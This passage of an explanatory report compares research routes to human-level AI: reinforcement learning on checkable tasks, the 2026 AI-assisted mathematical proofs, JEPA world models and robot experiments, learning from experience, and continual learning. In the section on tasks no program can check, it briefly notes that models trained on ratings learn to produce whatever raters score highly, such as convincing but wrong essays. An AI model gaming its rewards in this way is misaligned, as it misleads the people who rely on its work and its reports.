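| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

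The base models' correct answers are hard to explain as lucky guesses. Most of the mathematics tests check only the final answer, which a model could hit by chance in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a random program almost never passes every test.

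They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers and found it low, meaning that the base model was already likely to write them. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two problems. Their comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, is more informative. Distillation raised the score at every value of *k*, so the measure can detect new ability.

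A gap in the training method explains much of this. Cai and colleagues point out that problems where every attempt fails have no effect on the weights, even though these are the problems a model most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tried to raise the limit on what a model can solve. They sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed, picked 20 at or just beyond its limit, and trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to them before returning to ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) was 9.8 percentage points above the base models on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. This shows that a small amount of help can move the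 limit, but not that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the new reasoning came from the teacher. Somebody would still have to supply a teacher for problems that nobody can solve.

Longer training might let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@*k* improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one, and they left open whether much larger runs would change the result. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand what a model could solve. A plausible explanation is that skills learned on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one from almost zero to one in a hundred, at which point the model starts to earn rewards on the hard problem too.

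Treating the base model as an upper limit also has a more basic problem. Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer given astronomically many attempts, so pass@*k* is meaningful only for realistic values of *k*. Sharpening alone can also make a practically impossible task manageable, because errors compound over long tasks. Raising a model's reliability from 80% to 99.9% per step would raise its success rate on a 500-step argument from less than one in 10^48 to 61%. Many attempts can make up for poor reliability on competition problems, which have short solutions, but not on long tasks.

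### What the 2026 proofs add

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that reasoning models can go beyond the human work in their training data. The Navier–Stokes prize problem asked whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in three dimensions, and OpenAI's agents proved that they can. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger version of the result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

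Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran it through several independent checking programs. The proof was not in any existing text, and a 2025 base model could not realistically have produced it, however many times it was sampled.

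Expert guidance was part of the most famous of these results, but many of the others needed little of it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article reporting that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

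People who think training only sharpens existing ability still have a reasonable case. The proofs build heavily on earlier human ideas. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of a solution. It says its people and agents saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Pretraining also improved sharply in 2026, so better base models may explain part of the success.

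Most human mathematics builds on earlier ideas too, so this argument no longer shows that language models cannot produce important new results. It is still possible that the models combine known methods extremely well but do not invent the kind of framework that opens a new field. Hassabis's Einstein Test is meant to test for that kind of invention. The proofs also do not refute what Yue and colleagues measured, because nobody has published pass@*k* results for the base models behind them. Yue and colleagues' finding may hold for short training runs on small models but fail for much larger ones.

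### How little a single verdict teaches

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning extracts very little information per unit of compute. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, but the verdict of right or wrong at the end carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the verdict carries 0.08 bits on average.

Pretraining gives a model an error signal for every token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats is about 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits for 10,000 tokens. About 3,600 of those bits are error that a better model could remove. The gap between this feedback and a single judgment of the result widens as tasks get longer, because an agent that works for days may write millions of tokens before anyone can judge its work.

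But some bits are more useful than others. Much of what pretraining teaches is trivia, such as the usual wording of a cookie notice, whereas feedback on whether a proof is correct bears directly on the skill developers want. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that already knows a great deal, so it may need to change the model relatively little, and DeepSeek's seven-point jump suggests it can make those changes quickly. Developers can also get more feedback from a long task by checking parts of it, for example by running separate tests on each piece of a program.

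The argument is strongest against the hope that reinforcement learning could replace pretraining as a source of knowledge. A model could not efficiently learn the facts of organic chemistry from feedback that only marks each answer right or wrong. The argument is weaker against the view most supporters hold, that pretraining supplies the knowledge and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use it.

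### Tasks that no program can check

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky said after the proof that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Mathematics is the extreme case of a testable field. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, and they could confirm 17 million lines that nobody had read. No program can check a legal strategy, a lesson plan or a hiring decision in the same way.

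It is unclear how well skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML showed no acceleration even though it is a programming test, which is a small sign that skills transfer weakly to unfamiliar conditions.

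The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, is evidence for the opposing view. But the rise doesn't establish that skills transferred from mathematics and code, because developers also train models on ratings from people and other AI systems. Such ratings allow reinforcement learning on almost any task, but the reward is less reliable. The model learns to produce whatever the rater scores highly, which may be an essay that sounds convincing but is wrong.

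Some of the most valuable work also takes a long time to evaluate. A company may need five years to find out whether its strategy succeeded, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. The company can't try the strategy eight times from the same starting point and compare each attempt with the average.

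## The case for world models learned from video and action

Supporters of world models regard the ability to think through where each option would lead, without having to try it, as the core of intelligence. They want machines to acquire this ability from video and records of actions. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the human mind contains a small model of the world and of its own possible actions, according to the Chinese feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). Fortune (2026) traces many of today's attempts to build world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

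LeCun is the best-known advocate of this approach. He left Meta after 12 years and raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

LeCun set out his case at a computer vision conference in September 2026, and the Chinese technology site behind 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* published the talk. He compares what a language model reads with what a child sees. All the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes, and would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, each carrying about one byte per second. A child who is awake for ten hours a day therefore receives,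 by the age of four:

2,000,000 bytes per second × 3,600 seconds per hour × 14,600 hours ≈ 10^14 bytes

A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from the whole internet. The published talk puts the child's waking time at 60,000 hours, which must be an error because four years contain only 35,000 hours, but its total for the data is right.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are almost identical, while people usually write things down because someone else doesn't know them. People born blind also reach full human intelligence without visual data, although they still have touch, hearing and the ability to act. The comparison in bytes shows that video is a vast source of data, but not that intelligence depends on it.

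LeCun's point about the speed of learning is more persuasive. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas companies have billions of hours of driving recordings and still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks. LeCun's explanation is that people already know how objects behave, so they have little left to learn when they start a new task. Infants pick up much of this knowledge in their first months, when they can barely grasp anything, so he thinks they must learn it largely by watching.

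He also argues that a system cannot act intelligently if it cannot foresee the results of its actions. Oh (2026) adds in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that a system with a world model can keep the same model when its goal changes, because it learns how things work separately from deciding what to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, ties what a system learns to one task and its rewards.

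LeCun thinks that training on video exactly as developers train on text is the wrong way to get a world model. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is a fixed list. Even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256^196,608 possible versions, far too many to list. Much of a picture is also unpredictable. If a camera is filming the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody is about to walk in, which can't be predicted from the current frame. AMI Labs says it avoids generative methods for sensor data because of this unpredictability, though it accepts that they have been "astonishingly successful" for language.

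### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the future instead of the picture. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, built a small version with 15 million parameters. Its training repeats three steps:

1. A network called the encoder turns a video frame into a list of numbers, the frame's code.
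2. A second network, the predictor, takes this code and the action that the system performed, and predicts the code of the next frame.
3. The encoder processes the real next frame, and the training program adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the two codes.

The prediction error is

error = ‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

where z_t is the code of the frame at time *t* and a_t is the action. The bars and the square mean that the program subtracts the codes number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. If the predicted code is (0.4, 1.1) and the real one is (0.5, 0.9), the error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

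Training also changes the encoder, so the encoder can lower the prediction error by leaving out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. It keeps what can be predicted from the past, such as the path of a thrown ball.

A user gives the trained system a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. The system encodes the picture and searches for actions that would reach the goal. It starts with many random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to work out where each would end, and keeps those whose final code is closest to the goal's code. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process several times. After carrying out the first action or first few actions, it observes the real result and plans again. According to VentureBeat, LeCun also claims that systems built around explicit goals would be easier to control.

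JEPA training can easily fail through what researchers call representational collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same code. If that code is (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0) with zero error, but the model is useless because it can't distinguish a cup on the shelf from one on the floor. Language models and video generators don't have this problem because their targets come from the data, whereas a JEPA produces its own.

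Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse. One is to have a second copy of the encoder produce the targets. Training never adjusts this copy directly; its weights follow those of the main encoder slowly, as a running average, so the main encoder can't simply pull the targets towards an easy answer. Maes and colleagues note that theorists understand only partly why this works. Another is to freeze an encoder that somebody has already trained, but then the world model can use only what that encoder happens to capture. LeWorldModel adds a penalty instead:

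loss = prediction error + λ × penalty for badly spread codes

The penalty measures how far the codes are from a bell-shaped distribution along each of 1,024 random directions. Collapsed codes have no spread in any direction, so their penalty is high. The number λ, normally 0.1, sets how much the penalty counts.

### Models that generate the world

Other groups do predict the picture. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene that a user can move through, and each new frame depends on what the user does. According to 雷峰网, supporters of this approach are betting that a grasp of physical laws will emerge from pixels once the next frame is realistic enough. World Labs uses a more structured method, generating three-dimensional scenes out of millions of tiny particles. Because the geometry is part of the scene, a model doesn't have to generate it again whenever the viewer turns around.

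Dreamer 4 trains an agent inside a learned simulator of the video game Minecraft. The simulator predicts the result of each action the agent tries, and the agent learns from those predictions by reinforcement learning, without playing the real game. Once trained, the agent acts without using the simulator, which makes it fast. A JEPA planner is slower because it runs its model before every move, but a user can give it a new goal with a single picture. An agent like Dreamer 4's needs data that include rewards, and more training when the rewards change.

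People can watch generated video and see where the physics is wrong, but they can't read a JEPA's codes. Generated video might also supply training data for robots, since collecting enough in the real world is "a combination of impossible and expensive" (*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*). But a robot that practises in a generated world will also learn that world's mistakes.

### The V-JEPA 2 robot experiment

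In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tested whether a model trained mostly on internet video can control a robot. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions, by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the codes of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. They used no labels for the task or for whether the arm had succeeded.

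The team ran the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. For comparison they used Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the full collection from which the 62 hours came. The success rates, averaged over both laboratories, were:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
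|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For instance, the arm succeeded at placing the box more often than at grasping it, even though placing a box includes grasping it. On most tasks, the lead over Octo is still too large to be luck. That lead supports the claim that watching video can replace a good deal of robot data, but it can't show that prediction was the main reason for the lead, because the two systems also differ in how they process images and choose actions.

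Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. Picking up and placing an object took 18 actions, so the robot spent almost five minutes planning. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. It took four minutes per action, or over an hour for the whole task, and never placed an object successfully. This is good evidence that planning by generating video is slow, but weaker evidence that it produces worse plans. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and because it was so slow, they evaluated only 80 candidate actions per round with it, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2.

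In the comparison with Cosmos, the robot planned only one action ahead, and one action moved the arm by about 13 centimetres at most. It also had a lot of help from people. For the placing tasks, they gave it three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. This broke the task into steps for the robot, which is a large part of planning. People also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

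### What AMI Labs showed in 2026

Two papers from October 2026 address these limits. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes the first, H-JEPA, whose five authors all work at AMI Labs. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs. The top one predicts furthest ahead and passes intermediate goals to the one below, so a person doesn't need to supply them. With three levels, the success rate on Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze, rose from 18% to 73%.

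The second, *RoboJEPA* (2026), is about scale. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as V-JEPA 2's, and was trained on real recordings of several kinds of robot. The paper gives a scaling law for such models and reports that it accurately predicted results beyond the range used to fit it. This matters because scaling laws gave investors in language models a reason to pay for larger ones. The researchers released the trained models and code, so other laboratories can check the result.

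A third claim is harder to assess. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, reports a study from late October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Even if that is right, a better representation is useful only if the system can do something with it, and the small model could not do the larger one's work.

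JEPA models can learn useful predictions from video, control a robot arm for short tasks, improve with scale and, in simulation, set their own intermediate goals. So far, none of this work shows a JEPA model doing an hour of varied work, learning to drive in 20 hours or loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun argues that language models are inadequate because they lack these same abilities.

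### Do errors compound in generated text?

LeCun has another argument, which tries to show that language models must fail at long tasks. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off the correct path. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely correct is then (1 − e)^n, which gives:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
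| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better training lowers *e*, but this only delays the decline. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct and the dispute is over its assumptions: every token is equally risky, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

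The assumption that errors are permanent does the most damage to the argument. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, but at each step after a mistake it has a 10% chance of noticing and getting back on track. In the long run it is on track for a share of

0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 91%

of the steps, however long it works. The original formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps. The two calculations measure different things, since the formula requires every step to be right and the second requires only that the model is right at a given moment. For most work the second is closer to what people need, because nobody minds if a mathematician's notes contain a wrong turning that the mathematician later crossed out.

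Recent results fit the second picture much better. Without corrections, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of getting all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof right. That reliability wasn't necessary, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

Some tokens are also riskier than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, collected evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as those in a factual claim or a "not", depend on distant context, while the rest follow easily from the words around them. If 90 tokens in 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues think the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, though they have not measured this. If so, the chance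 of a fully correct answer would fall even more slowly as the text gets longer.

The worry about accumulating mistakes is still partly justified. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which each mistake stays in the text and makes later ones more likely. If the risk of a mistake is 1% at the first step and grows by 5% of its value at every step, it reaches 11% by step 50. Those numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't fit its model to data. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and many kinds of work have nothing like Lean to catch a wrong step. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of recovery, lowering that chance to 0.1% would leave the language model on track only 9% of the time.

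The argument about compounding errors also applies to JEPA. Assran and colleagues report that their model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead it predicts, because each prediction is fed into the next. Their remedy is to have the system act, observe the result and plan again. Like checking a proof, this catches errors before later steps build on them. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to give any system feedback, but not a reason to prefer world models to language models.

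### Little action data and short horizons

Internet video is plentiful, but it rarely records what people were trying to do or which movements they made. Oh distinguishes knowing what usually follows what from knowing what would happen if one acted differently. A model that has only watched people carry umbrellas on rainy days could conclude that umbrellas bring rain. To learn the effects of its own actions, a system needs data that records actions. V-JEPA 2 had over 16,000 hours of video without recorded actions for every hour with them. Its results suggest that a little action data can be enough for simple movements of a single robot arm. It is unclear how much a system would need for nursing or plumbing, where trying the wrong action can be dangerous.

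A world model can also predict well but plan poorly. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) independently tried to reproduce LeWorldModel, rebuilding it from scratch and training it on the game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but it could not reliably get him over the first large obstacle or to a goal far into the level. These failures may come from mistakes in one amateur project, but a planner that picks whatever looks closest to the goal will struggle whenever the right move is to step back first, for instance to take a run-up. Looking further ahead would help, but with ten possible actions per step, five steps give 100,000 possible sequences and ten steps give 10 billion. H-JEPA's intermediate goals are meant to avoid searching so many sequences, and they have worked in a maze.

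### From physical prediction to abstract thought

The case is weakest for cognitive work that doesn't involve handling objects. 蒋 reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says researchers don't know what a world model ought to represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. Supporters expect that higher layers of a JEPA could predict increasingly abstract things, from the position of a hand to the outcome of a negotiation. Researchers have started to try this beyond robotics. French Tech Journal describes a paper by Balestriero that applies the method to financial markets, though predicting prices is very different from understanding a contract.

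Language models have become very good at abstract work without any physical experience. LeCun accepts that they write code and win mathematics competitions, but replies that they still can't do what a house cat does. Whether this counts against them depends on the definition of human-level AI. Negele and colleagues use an economic definition that covers only cognitive work, so a system that does most office work but can't load a dishwasher could meet it. LeCun's examples are much stronger evidence that robots need world models than that AI legal assistants do. Researchers also disagree about whether language models already learn a world model from text.

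The two approaches may be combined in one system. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder, which had learned without any text, to a language model. The combination achieved leading scores among models with 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. In such a system, the language model could do the abstract reasoning and turn a spoken request into a goal, which would remove the need for goal pictures.

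### Secrecy

Outsiders can judge the published research but know little about what the companies are building with it. Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI Labs' work on world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Even the head of a company that supplies training data to such laboratories knew little about how they would use it. World Labs has since become a little more open, and released a system called Atlas to developers in November, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. It remains unclear whether AMI Labs has much better results than it has published.

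## The case for learning from experience instead of human data

David Silver and Rich Sutton think a machine should learn mainly by acting, unlike the world models that AMI Labs builds, which learn mostly by watching. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data keeps a system close to what people already know. An agent that acts, sees the results and receives rewards could go beyond that knowledge, and would never have to stop learning.

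Silver and Sutton share the worry that developers are running out of good human data. But they think AI trained on human text would be limited even if the supply were endless, because the text wouldn't include theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. Human ratings also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent can't learn that an idea the expert dislikes would have worked. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which are based on actual outcomes, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a new material.

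Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Even if learning from human data limited AI to what people already know, AI could still reach human level, since that only requires matching people. The limit matters more under definitions that require discovery, such as Hassabis's Einstein Test. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit Silver and Sutton's view better than they may seem to. The models that produced them started with human text, but they also learned from automatic checks, which Silver and Sutton count as experience.

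### How temporal-difference learning works

An agent that works for months needs to learn before it knows how everything will turn out. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, allows this. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation *s*. After every step, it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the new situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it now expects.

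Suppose an agent repairs software. In situation A it has read a fault report, and in situation B it has reproduced the fault. From B it repairs the fault, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The values of A and B both start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| Attempt | Step | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | V(A) = 0 |
| First | B to repair | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | V(B) = 0.5 |
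| Second | A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | V(A) = 0.225 |
| Second | B to repair | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | V(B) = 0.75 |

On the second attempt, the agent raises its estimate for A as soon as it reaches B, before it knows whether the repair will succeed. If every attempt succeeds, the values approach 1 for B and 0.9 for A. The agent can then choose actions that lead to situations with higher values.

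This gives the agent feedback at every step, whereas GRPO applies one final score to every step of an attempt. The drawback is that the agent learns from its own guesses. If V(B) is too high, V(A) will become too high as well, and the agent will keep heading for B until later results correct both.

### What AlphaZero showed

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver's team introduced in 2017, is the best-known case of learning without human examples. It received the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi and began by playing almost at random against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. AlphaZero then used the network to search ahead, which usually produced a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training shifted the network towards the moves the search preferred and towards the actual winner of each game. A better network made the next search better,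 and the cycle continued. (AlphaZero learned its estimates from final results, while an earlier backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used temporal differences.)

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

An experiment with its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, is more direct evidence that imitation limits performance. The team trained one network on the moves of human Go players and let another learn from self-play. The network trained on human moves was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play network was beating it within a day. The experiment compared experience with imitation alone, so it doesn't show that learning from experience works worse when it starts from human data.

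Games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact and their results are clear, so a computer can simulate them perfectly, and playing another game takes almost no extra resources. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has none of these advantages. Silver and Sutton accept that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones. They think agents that can use computers, together with flexible rewards, now make that possible.

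### What Ineffable Intelligence has disclosed

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build such a system (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in Europe. Four of the six people who joined as cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. In 2025 Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so Ineffable may automate part of its own research.

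The company has said much less about its method. Its press release, carried by Morningstar as *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, describes a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's announcement for the investor Sequoia, adds that the system will use no pretraining and will learn in a world built to teach it. Forgoing pretraining goes further than the 2025 essay, whose main example started from human proofs. Transformer expects a product to be a long way off, and Ineffable declined to tell Kahn more than the names of its new staff.

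### Why frozen weights matter

The more serious objection to language models is that they stop learning when developers release them. People learn throughout their working lives, so this would keep the models below human level on most definitions, whereas being limited to human knowledge would not.

Sutton regards this as a basic mistake about what learning is. "All learning is continual", he says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Javed, his former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning on 20 watts, which is about the power of a human brain, while a single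 high-end AI chip draws several hundred.

Sutton and Javed base their case on the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Every agent therefore has to work with approximations, and these go out of date. For example, a new employee has to learn which of a firm's suppliers deliver late and why its software fails on the last day of the month. Pretraining data doesn't include these details, and some of them will be different next year.

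### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Developers can't solve the problem just by leaving training switched on. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old knowledge because both depend on the same weights. For example, a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might learn to give 1 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 0.5. If developers then train it only on a new fact, that the input (1, 0) should also give 1, training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5 because the second input is zero. The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) has risen to 1.5.

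The network could have stored both facts, since weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer each time. Training didn't find those weights because the old example was no longer in the data. Mixing old examples with new ones prevents much of the forgetting, but a language model would have to keep training on a large sample of all its old data.

The other obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for long enough becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, measured this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler model. Over time, many of its units stopped responding to any input. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting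 a few of the least-used units to random values, and it preserved the network's ability to learn.

Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The published experiments support a narrower claim, because they tested plasticity and used networks that were tiny compared with a language model.

Newer work has addressed forgetting in language models directly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for each token. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots it used heavily for those facts and rarely for older knowledge. Performance on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights on the same facts. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when they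 learn a new task by reinforcement learning than by copying worked examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Both results make lasting updates look more practical, but neither team kept a model learning for months while it was in use.

### What notes, long contexts and retraining supply

Developers mostly avoid the problem by having the model write notes to read later, or keep a long record of its work in its context, the text it processes before each new token. They also train a new version on newer data every few months.

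Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a doctor's handwriting. A long context holds more detail but eventually fills up. If each job takes 50,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens holds 20 jobs. Retraining does change the weights, but it is slow and usually gives every customer the same model. A firm may also not want its private records to help train a model its competitors use.

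Silver and Sutton's definition allows these substitutes. They write in a footnote to their essay that an agent may adapt by any means, including through its context. The dispute is therefore over how much a system can learn this way, which researchers can measure.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played. A score of 100% means the player finished every level in no more actions than people needed.

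The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, and scores then rose very fast. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported the others, as of December, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
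| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The developer's system also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Better memory also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $19,000, because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

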